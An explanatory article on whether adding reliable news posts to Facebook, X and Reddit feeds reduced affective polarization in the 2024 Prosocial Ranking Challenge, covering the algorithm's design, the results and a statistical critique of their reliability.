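# Adding high-quality news to social media feeds to reduce polarization: evidence and limits

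## What does it mean to add news to a feed, and how is polarization measured?

Adding news to a social media feed means inserting news outlets' posts that the platform would not otherwise have shown, while keeping the rest of the feed. Some researchers propose this as a way to reduce dislike between supporters of rival political parties. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* as one of five alternative feed algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. The idea draws on computer science research on how platforms choose posts and political science research on how people feel about their opponents.

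### How a platform builds a feed

A feed is the scrolling list of posts a user sees when opening a platform, and feed ranking is the automatic choice and ordering of those posts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, all the large platforms rank posts in roughly the same way. A fast first step, candidate generation, cuts the available posts down to a few hundred. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, for example by liking, commenting or sharing. The platform sorts the posts by those predictions and makes some adjustments, for instance so that one prolific poster does not fill the screen.

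The score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

The code that X published in 2026 follows the same arithmetic, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. A sober news report has a 3% chance of a like from some user, a 0.2% chance of a comment and a 0.1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.07. A quarrelsome post has the same chance of a like but a 2% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a share, and scores 0.43. It goes far above the report, even if the user would have read the report with more interest, because quiet reading does not enter the sum. (Some platforms do count attention of a kind. YouTube, for one, ranks by expected watch time.)

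Platforms may care about revenue or whether users are content, but they have no good way to tell how showing a particular post affects either. They rank by engagement as a proxy because it gives them feedback on every post.

News can drop out at either step. On Facebook the candidates have mostly been posts from friends and from pages the user follows, so a person who follows no news outlet sees news only when a friend shares it. If a news post becomes a candidate, it may still score too low for the user to see it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. In 2018 Facebook also introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing less from media and brands and more from friends and family.

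In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that each participant would see in X's chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and in its algorithmic feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). News organisations supplied 26.7% of the chronological posts and 11.3% of the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for the chronological posts. X's algorithm was therefore showing people less news than they would have seen from the accounts they followed, but the comparison does not establish whether this was due to engagement prediction or some other preference built into the ranking.

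A low engagement score is weak evidence that users would not read missing news if it appeared in their feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm picked for them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop of industry and academic experts, concludes that platforms can keep more users by also ranking on signs of quality and on surveys that ask people what they want to see. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, argues from an experiment with news subscriptions on Facebook that people often read news because it turns up, without having looked for it.

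### Four ways to change a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's call for entries to the experiment, asked for programs that take a list of posts and return a new list. A program could reorder, remove or add posts. In practice, this allows four kinds of change, and one small feed can show the differences between them.

A feed might show ten posts in this order: a wedding photo, an angry post about the other party, a recipe, a football clip, a political insult, a friend's new job, a local newspaper's report on the school budget, a dog video, a concert notice and a question about plumbing. Two posts are hostile and one is news.

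- Adding: a news agency's report goes in at fourth place. The feed now has eleven posts, and everything from the football clip down moves one place lower.
- Replacing: the agency report takes the place of the angry post, which disappears.
- Upranking: the newspaper's report moves from seventh place to first. Nothing enters or leaves.
- Downranking: the angry post and the insult move to the bottom. They are still there for anyone who scrolls that far.

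Many users do not scroll that far, so the table also counts what a person sees who stops after five posts.

| Change | Posts in feed | First five posts | Whole feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 hostile, 0 news | 2 hostile, 1 news |
| Adding | 11 | 1 hostile, 1 news | 2 hostile, 2 news |
| Replacing | 10 | 1 hostile, 1 news | 1 hostile, 2 news |
| Upranking news | 10 | 1 hostile, 1 news | 2 hostile, 1 news |
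| Downranking hostility | 10 | 0 hostile, 1 news | 2 hostile, 1 news |

Adding news deletes nothing, but it pushes other posts down, so a user who stops scrolling early may no longer see the insult. If such users become less hostile, the cause may be the added news or the missing insult. Upranking can only move up posts the platform has already supplied, so it can't help a feed with no news. Real programs also mix these types. One of the other algorithms in the Challenge replaced political posts and inserted additional political posts when a feed had too few.

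### Dislike and disagreement

Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing party's supporters relative to one's own. Political scientists had been debating whether Americans' policy views had grown more extreme or whether a mostly centrist public had merely sorted itself into the parties that fitted its views. *Affect, Not Ideology*, by Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, argued for studying affective polarization as a separate subject by looking at social distance, which is roughly how close people are willing to let members of another group come, for example as friends or in-laws. A later review by Iyengar and others (2019) links the feeling to identity. People who think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans tend to view their own group favorably and the other group unfavorably.

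People can dislike supporters of the other party even when they agree with them on policy. Two neighbours may want the same minimum wage and border policy and still hope that their children do not marry across party lines. Mason (2015) describes an American electorate that may agree on many things and still cannot get along. People can also disagree about an issue such as abortion and remain friends. Levy therefore calculated two scores, one from twenty questions about issues and political figures and another from five questions about attitudes to the parties.

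Researchers usually measure polarization with the feeling thermometer, a question that the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, has asked for decades. Stray and colleagues asked participants to rate each party's voters from 0 (very cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very warm). The thermometer gap is a participant's rating of their own side minus their rating of the other.

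Suppose a Democrat named Dana rates Democratic voters at 75 degrees and Republican voters at 25, a gap of 50. Three months later the ratings are 73 and 26, a gap of 47. Two degrees of the narrowing came from cooling toward Democrats and only one from warming toward Republicans. The gap can shrink without anyone liking their opponents more, so it helps to look at the two ratings separately when a study reports them.

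Fiorina (2024) is sceptical that things are as bad as the literature's talk of poison and hatred suggests, and points out that the main measure behind such talk is this one survey item. Partly to avoid relying on a single question, researchers combine several into an index.

Stray and colleagues used the two thermometers and two questions that ask how comfortable the person is having friends from each party, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because degrees and comfort points are different units, the researcher first puts each answer on a common scale by subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers among people. Say the average rating is 70 for one's own side and 30 for the other side, and both have an SD of 20. Dana's first ratings become +0.25 and −0.25. The researcher flips the sign of the rating for the other side, so that higher always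 means more polarized, and averages the two to get 0.25. If the friendship answers, treated the same way, come to 0.15, Dana's index is the average of the two results, 0.20, which means Dana is a little more polarized than average.

Studies then report effects in standard deviations (SDs). In the Challenge, the thermometer gap averaged about 40 degrees with an SD of about 35, so an effect of 0.04 SD is roughly 0.04 × 35 = 1.4 degrees. This conversion assumes that the thermometer moved by as many SDs as the index, half of which comes from the friendship questions. An average shift of 1.4 degrees could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in fourteen shifted by 20 degrees while the rest did not change.

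Indexes with the same name can include different questions. Levy's includes whether a person finds it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. Stray and colleagues asked nearly the same question but counted it under empathy, a separate outcome. Levy's thermometer also measured feelings toward the parties, while theirs measured feelings toward the parties' voters, and a person can feel colder toward a party than toward the people who vote for it. Effects of 0.04 SD in two studies are therefore comparable in size but do not measure quite the same thing.

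### Slant and quality

Slant is how far an outlet leans left or right. Levy took it from a dataset that scores 500 news sites by the self-described ideology of the Facebook users who shared their articles. A score near −1 means an outlet is completely liberal, near 0 middle-of-the-road, and near +1 completely conservative. The scores don't account for what the articles say, and every article gets its site's score, so a hurricane report from a site at +0.6 is scored the same as that site's most partisan editorial.

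Pro-attitudinal news comes from outlets that lean toward the reader's own side, and counter-attitudinal news comes from outlets that lean toward the opposite side. Fox News, one of the conservative outlets in Levy's experiment, is therefore pro-attitudinal for a conservative and counter-attitudinal for a liberal. An outlet with a slant near zero is neither for most people.

In these experiments, high-quality news means news from outlets that rating organisations score as reliable. The rating applies to the outlet, not to each article. Moehring, in work on Reddit's news feed, treats a publisher's credibility rating separately from its political slant, since outlets anywhere on the political spectrum can be reliable or unreliable. Adding reliable news to a feed therefore doesn't determine whether a user sees outlets that share their politics or oppose them. In the two main experiments, Levy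 picked popular outlets with a clear slant, while Stray and colleagues picked outlets for reliability and then balanced the selection across left, centre and right.

### Being offered news and taking it

People who follow news from the other side may have been less hostile to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would prove little about the effect of the news. Experimenters avoid this problem with random assignment, using a computer to choose at random who gets the treatment. With enough people, the groups, or arms, start out alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured.

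Random assignment determines who receives an offer, but people choose whether to accept it. Suppose 2,000 people join a study, and 1,000 of them, chosen at random, are invited to subscribe to a newspaper whose politics lean opposite to their own. Half of those invited subscribe, and nobody in the control group does. Two months later, the average thermometer gap is 40 degrees in the control group and 39 among everyone invited.

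The intention-to-treat effect (ITT) is the average difference between everyone invited and everyone in the control group, whether or not they subscribed. Here it is −1 degree. This estimates the average effect a platform would see if it made the offer to all its users.

The treatment-on-treated effect (TOT) is the estimated effect on those who subscribed because of the offer. If the offer has no effect on people who turn it down, the whole change must come from the 500 who accepted. An average change of 1 degree across all 1,000 people is then an average of 2 degrees across the 500 subscribers. In general, if nobody in the control group subscribes, TOT = ITT ÷ share who took up the offer, here −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2. This estimate applies to people willing to accept the offer. It can't be used to predict how being made to subscribe would affect the other 500, who may well have refused because they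 dislike that newspaper.

The two estimates are almost the same when nearly everyone complies. Gauthier and colleagues found that 89% of the participants whose feed settings they could observe were using the setting they were assigned. When an algorithm inserts posts directly, users don't have to accept anything, although they can still scroll past the posts.

### Why news might help, and why it might not

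The designers of the Add News algorithm mainly hoped to make people more knowledgeable, more interested in politics and more accurate in their beliefs. The algorithm might also reduce hostility by correcting what people believe about each other. Stray and colleagues cite research in which partisans think their opponents' opinions are more extreme and more uniform than they really are. If a user sees the other side only through friends' mockery, an ordinary report from an outlet the other side reads might correct that impression.

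The opposite expectation is at least as old. Levy starts from the worry, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out at length, that social media polarizes people by showing them news that matches their ideology. A balanced set of outlets does not remove this worry, because it still shows every partisan some news from their own side. Political news also contains scandals, accusations and the two parties attacking each other, especially near an election. Someone whose feed was mostly recipes and dog videos would now get regular reminders of the parties' conflict from sources they have good reason to believe.

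## What happened when news was added to feeds during the 2024 US election?

For about three months around the 2024 presidential election, an algorithm called Add News inserted extra news posts into the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of about 1,400 Americans. It was one of five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Participants' affective polarization fell slightly, by 0.044 standard deviations, compared with that of people whose feeds were unchanged. The extra news had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, well-being, views on political violence or trust in other people.

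### A contest for better feeds

The Challenge began in January 2024 as a contest in which Stray and colleagues offered $60,000 in prizes for ranking programs and promised to run the best ones on real feeds. Researchers outside the platforms have many ideas for better feeds but few ways to test them. Academic judges scored each entry on whether it had a plausible theory of how different posts would change people, whether it would improve on current feeds, and whether its software was fast and secure enough to use. The organisers also warned entrants not to make feeds so unpleasant that people would leave the study, because the groups would no longer be comparable if more people left one than another.

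The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries and announced eight finalists. Half of the finalists proposed ranking some content lower in the feed, such as moral outrage or links to unreliable sites. Muhammed Haroon, Anshuman Chhabra and Magdalena Wojcieszak proposed showing people more credible news, matched to their interests, to increase political knowledge. Wojcieszak was also a judge. Under the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisers were to remove names from the entries and keep judges from scoring any entry in which they had a conflict of interest.

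The organisers had planned to test up to five winners, but recruiting participants was slow and expensive, so they settled on three, including the news entry. They added two algorithms they chose themselves, which used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw paid part of the cost of testing these two.

### How the extension changed a feed

The experiment did not need the platforms' permission. Each participant installed an extension, an add-on for the Chrome browser. When a participant opened Facebook, the page requested posts from Facebook's servers. The extension intercepted the posts and sent their text to the researchers' server, where an algorithm produced a new list for the page to display. Many research extensions instead edit the page itself after the posts have arrived. Stray and colleagues avoided this because the code of a platform's page is fragile to work with,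 according to their September 2024 slides.

The extension changed only the first posts of each visit. It collected 50 posts on X and Reddit. Facebook sends posts in groups of five, so waiting for 50 would have left users with an empty page for too long. The extension therefore fetched 10 Facebook posts first and another 35 in the background. It did not move advertisements, or photos and videos without text.

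All this slowed the feeds, typically by one or two seconds. To keep the delay from distorting the comparison, the researchers sent the control group's posts through the same server, which returned them unchanged after the same half-second wait. They also phased in the delay over each person's first two weeks, before any algorithm started, so that a suddenly slow page would not drive people away.

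According to Stray and colleagues, earlier extensions of this type could not add posts, so they could not show news that the platform had left out of the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, warn that an invented post needs working buttons for likes, comments and shares, and that participants may behave differently if they find a button that doesn't work. Add News instead inserted posts that already existed on the platform. The organisers had told entrants early on that adding posts "may be the most powerful strategy".

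The extension worked only on computers. The researchers accepted people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop or laptop, so up to 70% of a participant's use could be on a phone, where the feed stayed the same. In the browser, people in the Add News and control groups averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and under two on Reddit.

### The participants and the other arms

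More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, most of them through commercial survey firms. About 17,000 installed the extension, and many removed it within days. The main sample is the 9,386 people who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. They could earn $5 for each of two later surveys, and the team raised this payment to $10 for people who were slow to answer before the election. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* puts the cost of the whole project at almost a million dollars.

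The sample leaned left, with 62% of participants calling themselves Democrats or saying they felt closer to the Democratic Party. Sixty-five percent were white and 43% had a college degree. The recruiters told participants that the study would make small changes to what they saw, but participants did not know which algorithm they had.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the study's public registration, describes the random assignment. A random number generator in the extension put each person in one of six groups, and the control group was to be twice as large as any other. It ended up with 2,729 people, and Add News with 1,444. (The group sizes add up to slightly more than 9,386 because they include about 300 people who never finished the first survey.) The other four arms were:

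- **Uprank Bridging** (1,312 people) moved up posts and comments that software scored as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** (1,400) did the same and also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** (1,391) replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that go against political stereotypes, for example a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
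- **Diverse Approval** (1,433) replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable.

Add News was the only arm that inserted posts without removing any.

Participants took the first survey when they signed up, between July and October 2024. The second ran from 29 October to 5 November, the week before the election, and received 5,700 responses. The third ran from 10 to 20 January 2025, shortly before the inauguration, and received 3,739. The extension also put one short question a week into people's feeds, but few answered, and the answers showed no effects.

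### How Add News chose its posts

The algorithm worked in six steps. The first five ran in the background, so a queue of posts was ready when the user opened a feed.

1. **Choose the outlets.** The designers took the lists of highly reliable sources from NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two companies that rate news outlets, and kept 95 outlets that appeared on both. (The midpoint update gives the number as 245.)
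2. **Collect their posts.** Every few hours, a program gathered new posts from the outlets' own accounts on Facebook and X. On Reddit it searched news forums and kept posts that linked to one of the outlets. A post was eligible if it was at most 48 hours older than the newest post collected.
3. **Weight them by slant.** Left-leaning outlets had a weight of 25% in the sampling, moderate outlets 50% and right-leaning outlets 25%.
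4. **Sample the user's past feed.** The algorithm looked up the posts that the platform had served in the user's last 100 requests, dropped any shorter than 20 characters and picked 50 at random.
5. **Match news to that sample.** For each of the 50 posts, the algorithm found the five news posts with the most similar text. Each news post scored one point for every time it was among the five. The 50 highest scorers went into the user's queue in random order.
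6. **Insert them.** Posts from the queue appeared among the platform's own posts, up to a ceiling of 15% of the user's posts that day. The same post could not appear twice within 48 hours.

Added posts could make up at most 15% of a user's feed, so someone who got 85 posts from the platform in a day could receive at most 15 more, for a total of 100.

To compare texts in step 5, the algorithm used a language model that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists *a* and *b* are is cosine similarity:

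similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

A small example shows how the matching works. Suppose the sample has four posts instead of 50 and there are four news posts to choose from, one from a left-leaning outlet, two from moderate outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. Each sampled post gives a point to its two nearest news posts instead of five. With invented similarities, the result might be:

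| Post from the past feed | Teachers' union endorses candidates (left) | Inflation slows (moderate) | World Series preview (moderate) | Candidates clash over gas prices (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a grocery bill | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Joke about gas prices | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Baseball clip | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Question about a new school | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
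| **Points** | **1** | **3** | **1** | **3** |

If the queue has room for two posts, the inflation report and the story about gas prices are added. The inflation report got its third point from the baseball clip, although the two are hardly alike. The clip's second point had to go to some post, and the other two were even less similar to the clip.

The left-leaning outlet supplied a quarter of the available news but none of the news in the queue. This can happen in the real algorithm too. Stray and colleagues relied on the variety of outlets for political balance and did not try to preserve it when they personalized the posts. Although the pool of news was balanced, a user could therefore get mostly news from their own side or mostly news from the other, depending on which outlets had written about the subjects in their feed.

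The matching also relied on the posts the platform had shown a user, whether or not the user had expressed any interest in them. If Facebook had been showing someone many arguments about immigration, Add News would tend to add reports on immigration. The designers wanted to spread information about public affairs, but no step checked whether a post was about politics, so a baseball fan could have received a lot of reliable news about baseball.

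### Three months of added news

Stray and colleagues describe the experiment as lasting six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Add News started late because the software took longer than planned. It began on X and Reddit on 5 October and on Facebook on 21 October, which gives the following number of days before each survey:

| Platform | Survey before the election | Survey in January |
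|---|---|---|
| X and Reddit | 24 to 31 days | 97 to 107 days |
| Facebook | 8 to 15 days | 81 to 91 days |

Participants thus had about three months of added news before the last survey. (Even the two arms that began in early September ran for only about four and a half months by then.)

The program that collected Facebook posts also broke down around the week of 29 October, when the pre-election survey took place. The 48-hour limit counted back from the newest post collected, not the current time, so old posts would have remained eligible during the breakdown. Facebook users in this arm may therefore have seen some stale news in the last days of the campaign. Participants spent more time on Facebook than on the other sites, so the pre-election survey is a weak test of the algorithm.

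### What changed

An election can change how people feel about the other party regardless of what is in their feeds. To separate the effect of Add News from such shifts, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the average change in the control group from the average change in the Add News arm. In an invented example, if the average polarization index fell from 0.10 to 0.04 in the Add News arm and from 0.10 to 0.08 in the control group, the estimated effect would be −0.06 − (−0.02) = −0.04.

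The model that Stray and colleagues used for the surveys extends this to three surveys:

Y<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + βD<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Y<sub>it</sub> is the score of person *i* in survey *t*. α<sub>i</sub> is that person's usual level, so a very partisan participant affects the estimate only through changes in their score. δ<sub>t</sub> is whatever shifted for everyone between surveys, such as the mood after the election. D<sub>it</sub> is 1 if the person's algorithm had started and 0 otherwise. β is the effect of the algorithm, and ε<sub>it</sub> is the remaining variation.

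The model estimates a single effect, β, for both later surveys. The published figure therefore combines people's feelings after one to four weeks of added news with their feelings after three months, and does not show whether the effect grew or faded. It is also an intention-to-treat estimate, so it includes people who seldom opened the three sites on a computer.

These are the estimates for Add News, in standard deviations. The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move an estimate. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.

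| Outcome | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.044 | 0.017 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Empathy for the other party | −0.049 | 0.039 | −0.125 to 0.027 |
| Well-being | −0.016 | 0.028 | −0.071 to 0.039 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.036 | 0.027 | −0.017 to 0.089 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | 0.024 | 0.041 | −0.056 to 0.104 |
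| Trust in other people | 0.068 | 0.042 | −0.014 to 0.150 |

Polarization is the only outcome here whose interval excludes zero. Converted to degrees as before, the effect is equivalent to narrowing the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees, though this may be an underestimate. Across all five algorithms together, the index fell by 0.027 and the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. At that ratio, Add News would have narrowed the gap by about 2.4 degrees. Stray and colleagues estimate that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so Add News would have reversed between two and a half and four years of that growth among these participants.

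In the pooled results, about half of the fall in the index came from people feeling warmer toward the other side and half from people feeling cooler toward their own. Add News may have followed the same pattern.

The other estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects. The interval for empathy includes both a fall nearly three times the size of the drop in polarization and a small rise. The estimate for support for violence is a slight increase, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimated effect on well-being, measured by how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active or rested in the past two weeks, is close to zero.

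Stray and colleagues interpret a positive estimate for trust as an increase in trust. But the survey's slider ran from 0 ("most people can be trusted") to 100 ("you can't be too careful"), so their interpretation is right only if they reversed the answers before the analysis. This matters little for Add News, because its estimate for trust could easily be due to chance.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it expects larger effects if a platform adopted these algorithms, partly because the platform could also change the feeds on people's phones. That seems reasonable for an algorithm that reached participants for only a few minutes a day. But the experiment can't confirm it, and more news could also increase any unwanted effects.

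Reducing polarization was an aim of the other four algorithms. The designers of Add News wanted to inform people, but the algorithm had no detectable effect on the surveys' test of news knowledge. The researchers had some reason to expect it to reduce polarization as well, because Levy's experiment with news subscriptions on Facebook had found a reduction. They had registered affective polarization in advance as one of ten main outcomes, so they did not choose it after seeing the results. But with ten outcomes and five algorithms, a few results can look convincing by chance.

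## How reliable is that result?

By itself, the Add News result would be unlikely to arise by chance, but its statistical significance becomes borderline after a correction for the four other algorithms in the experiment. The true effect is probably smaller than the published 0.044 SD.

### Could it be chance?

The estimate is −0.044 SD with a standard error of 0.017, which puts it about 2.6 standard errors below zero. If Add News had no effect, about one experiment in a hundred would produce an estimate at least that far from zero in either direction. This probability, about 0.01, is the p-value.

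Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But any of the five algorithms could have produced such a result by chance. If none of them worked and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For Add News that gives 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, which is right at the threshold. Stray and colleagues mark results with p-values below 0.01, and this one is unmarked, so the exact corrected figure is probably just above 0.05.

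Bonferroni is somewhat too strict here because all five arms share one control group, which makes their errors correlated. A more lenient method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. With five tests, the two smallest p-values both pass if the larger is below 2/5 × 0.05 = 0.02. The second smallest p-value, for the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" arm, is about 0.014, so both arms pass.

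There were also ten main outcomes, and the public registration by Beknazar-Yuzbashev names no correction for them. Multiplying by all fifty combinations of arm and outcome would raise the p-value for Add News to about 0.5. That is the right correction for someone who wants to know whether any of the algorithms changed anything. It is too harsh for someone who only ever wanted to know about polarization. (One Add News result would survive even this correction: participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.)

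### Why the true effect is probably smaller

With a standard error of 0.017 SD, an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 0.017 = 0.033 SD from zero to be significant. If the true effect of Add News were 0.027 SD, the average for all five algorithms, an experiment this size would detect it only when chance exaggerated it. Only about 36% of such experiments would find a significant reduction, and those reductions would average about 0.045 SD, which is almost exactly the published figure.

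The estimates for the five arms run from −0.011 to −0.044. Chance alone would produce about that much spread if all five algorithms had the same true effect, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it lacks the statistical power to tell them apart. Add News has the largest estimate, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large. A cautious guess for its true effect therefore lies between the average of the five and its own estimate.

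Stray and colleagues also note that all five estimates point toward less polarization. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, calls this the most striking finding, while noting that only two of the five are significant. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because all five algorithms were compared with the same control group. If the comparisons were independent, five useless algorithms would all appear to reduce polarization one time in 32. But an unusually polarized control group would make every algorithm look good at once. With a shared control group twice the size of each arm, the chance rises to about one in nine.

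### The pooled result and the 1.5 degrees

Stray and colleagues' main result is for all five algorithms combined, not for Add News alone. They preregistered a comparison of everyone who had any of the algorithms with the control group, as well as a test of each arm. The pooled effect is −0.027 SD (standard error 0.012, p ≈ 0.02). It needs no correction for the number of arms because it is a single test.

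The pooled result is stronger evidence that changing a feed can reduce polarization, but weaker evidence about news, because most of the pooled participants did not have Add News. It also does not independently confirm the Add News result, since it includes that arm. The other four estimates in the pool average about −0.022.

The figure that people quote most often, a fall of 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap, is also pooled. These are the parts of the pooled result:

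| Measure | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization index (SD) | −0.027 | 0.012 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Thermometer gap (degrees) | −1.480 | 0.786 | −3.02 to 0.06 |
| Gap in comfort with friends from each party (points, from 1–7 ratings) | −0.065 | 0.042 | −0.147 to 0.017 |
| Feeling toward the other party (SD) | 0.025 | 0.017 | −0.008 to 0.058 |
| Feeling toward one's own party (SD) | −0.028 | 0.020 | −0.067 to 0.011 |

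Only the index has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The p-value for the thermometer gap is about 0.06, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The two results are consistent, because the index combines several questions, which averages out some of the noise in each. Any mention of the 1.5-degree fall should include its interval, which runs from a fall of three degrees to no change. The claim that the algorithms reversed two and a half years of rising polarization is based on the same estimate, so it is just as uncertain.

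### Is it an improvement to like your own side less?

About half of the pooled fall came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Neither half is statistically significant on its own, so the true split could be quite different.

Whether it is good for people to cool toward their own party depends on which harm of polarization is the concern. Stray and colleagues describe harmful polarization as strong loyalty to one's own group combined with hostility to the other. On that view, the cooling is part of the benefit, because voters who are less attached to their party may judge its leaders more critically. But if the concern is that people will shun, mistreat or attack their opponents, only their feelings toward those opponents matter, and the benefit is about half as large as the index suggests.

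The problem is easier to see in the friendship questions. A participant who becomes less comfortable having friends from their own party counts as less polarized, though few people would consider that an improvement. Someone who comes to dislike everyone involved in politics can also get a lower score if their ratings of their own side drop more, since those ratings usually start higher. Stray and colleagues report a small pooled increase in trust in other people, which would be evidence against this kind of general dislike if they read the scale in the right direction. The trust estimate for Add News alone is too uncertain to help.

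### What the comparison assumes

The difference-in-differences method assumes that, without the added news, the Add News arm and the control group would have changed by the same amount on average. This can be hard to justify in studies without random assignment, but here a random number generator formed the groups, so events such as an assassination attempt or a televised debate should have affected both similarly. The method also assumes that the added news did not affect the control group, for instance because Add News users shared it. This is a minor concern because the few thousand participants were scattered across the United States.

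The researchers also had little opportunity to choose their measure after seeing the answers. Stray and colleagues write that they added this arm to the registration before it started. The registry's latest change was published on 22 October, 17 days after Add News began on X and Reddit, though it may have been submitted earlier. Either way, the first follow-up survey did not open until 29 October.

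### People who dropped out

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 were included in the main sample and 3,739 answered the last survey.

Losing participants in the first week cannot bias the comparison, because no algorithm started until a participant had been in the study for at least 14 days. It does affect which people the result describes. Moving the cutoff to two days or two weeks hardly changes the pooled effect, which becomes −0.027 or −0.025, respectively.

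Later dropout is potentially more serious. The method needs at least two surveys from the same person, and only 53% of the sample answered at least one follow-up. That leaves fewer than 800 people in the Add News arm. The published sample size for the estimate, 5,482, is the number of survey responses from this arm and the control group, so most people are counted two or three times.

About 53.4% of the control group and 54.1% of the Add News group answered a follow-up, a difference well within chance. But different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. If the added news infuriated some strong partisans and they uninstalled the extension, while the same number of people left the control group out of boredom, the Add News group would look less polarized than it should. To check for this, Stray and colleagues combined all five algorithms and used characteristics such as party,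 income and initial polarization to predict who would stay. The predictions were equally accurate for people with and without an algorithm.

Such a test cannot rule out unmeasured differences, but they would have to be large to explain the whole result. If the infuriated people made up a tenth of those who would otherwise have answered, their polarization would have had to rise by about 0.4 SD, or about 14 degrees on the thermometer gap, which would be a very strong reaction to a few news posts a day.

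### Would it hold for other people?

Only 3.7% of the people who started the screening survey ended up in the sample. Participants used Chrome on a computer and agreed to let researchers record and alter their feeds in exchange for a small payment. About half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. People whose social media use was more than 70% on phones could not join and might respond differently.

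The sample's surplus of Democrats may matter less. The pooled effect was −0.026 SD among Democrats and −0.032 SD among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample with equal numbers of Democrats and non-Democrats would have produced nearly the same average. Stray and colleagues have not published this breakdown for Add News. Its effect could differ between the two parties if, for example, Republicans trust its outlets less.

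In another check, the researchers removed everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the algorithms could start. The pooled effect shrank to −0.015 SD and was no longer significant. This drop is probably noise. If it occurred because the algorithms work mainly on X, heavy users of X should show the largest effects. But when the researchers removed only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the effect stayed at −0.027. Rough arithmetic from these figures gives an effect of about −0.05 among people who barely used X and −0.03 among those who used it more. The check still shows how easily the pooled result can lose its significance.

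Stray and colleagues suggest that the short questions in people's feeds showed no effects because few people answered them. Their figures support this explanation. For feelings toward the other party, rated from 0 to 10, the estimate is −0.469 with a standard error of 0.463. If those are points on the scale, the margin of error is about nine degrees on the usual 0-to-100 feeling thermometer. An estimate that imprecise could not have detected a change of one or two degrees, so the null result is almost no evidence for or against an effect of that size.

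The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team responds to doubts about the small effect by arguing that it could last a long time. One-off treatments, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, reduce the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect fades. A platform can run an algorithm indefinitely, and the team calls the effects of such a change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment was too short to establish this, since the last follow-up survey came after only about three months of added news. Both follow-up surveys also took place while the algorithms were running, so they cannot show whether the effect would last after the added news stopped.

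### What a decisive replication would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Stray and colleagues posted their paper in March. The Prosocial Design Network, which keeps an online library of evidence about platform design, still cited that version in September in *Upranking Civility*, its entry on another arm of the experiment. The team plans at least two more papers and a public release of the data. The paper lists data availability as "TBD", so outsiders cannot yet check, for example, whether people who received more added news changed more. Independent work would be especially useful because Stray, who led the study, also helped build Add News.

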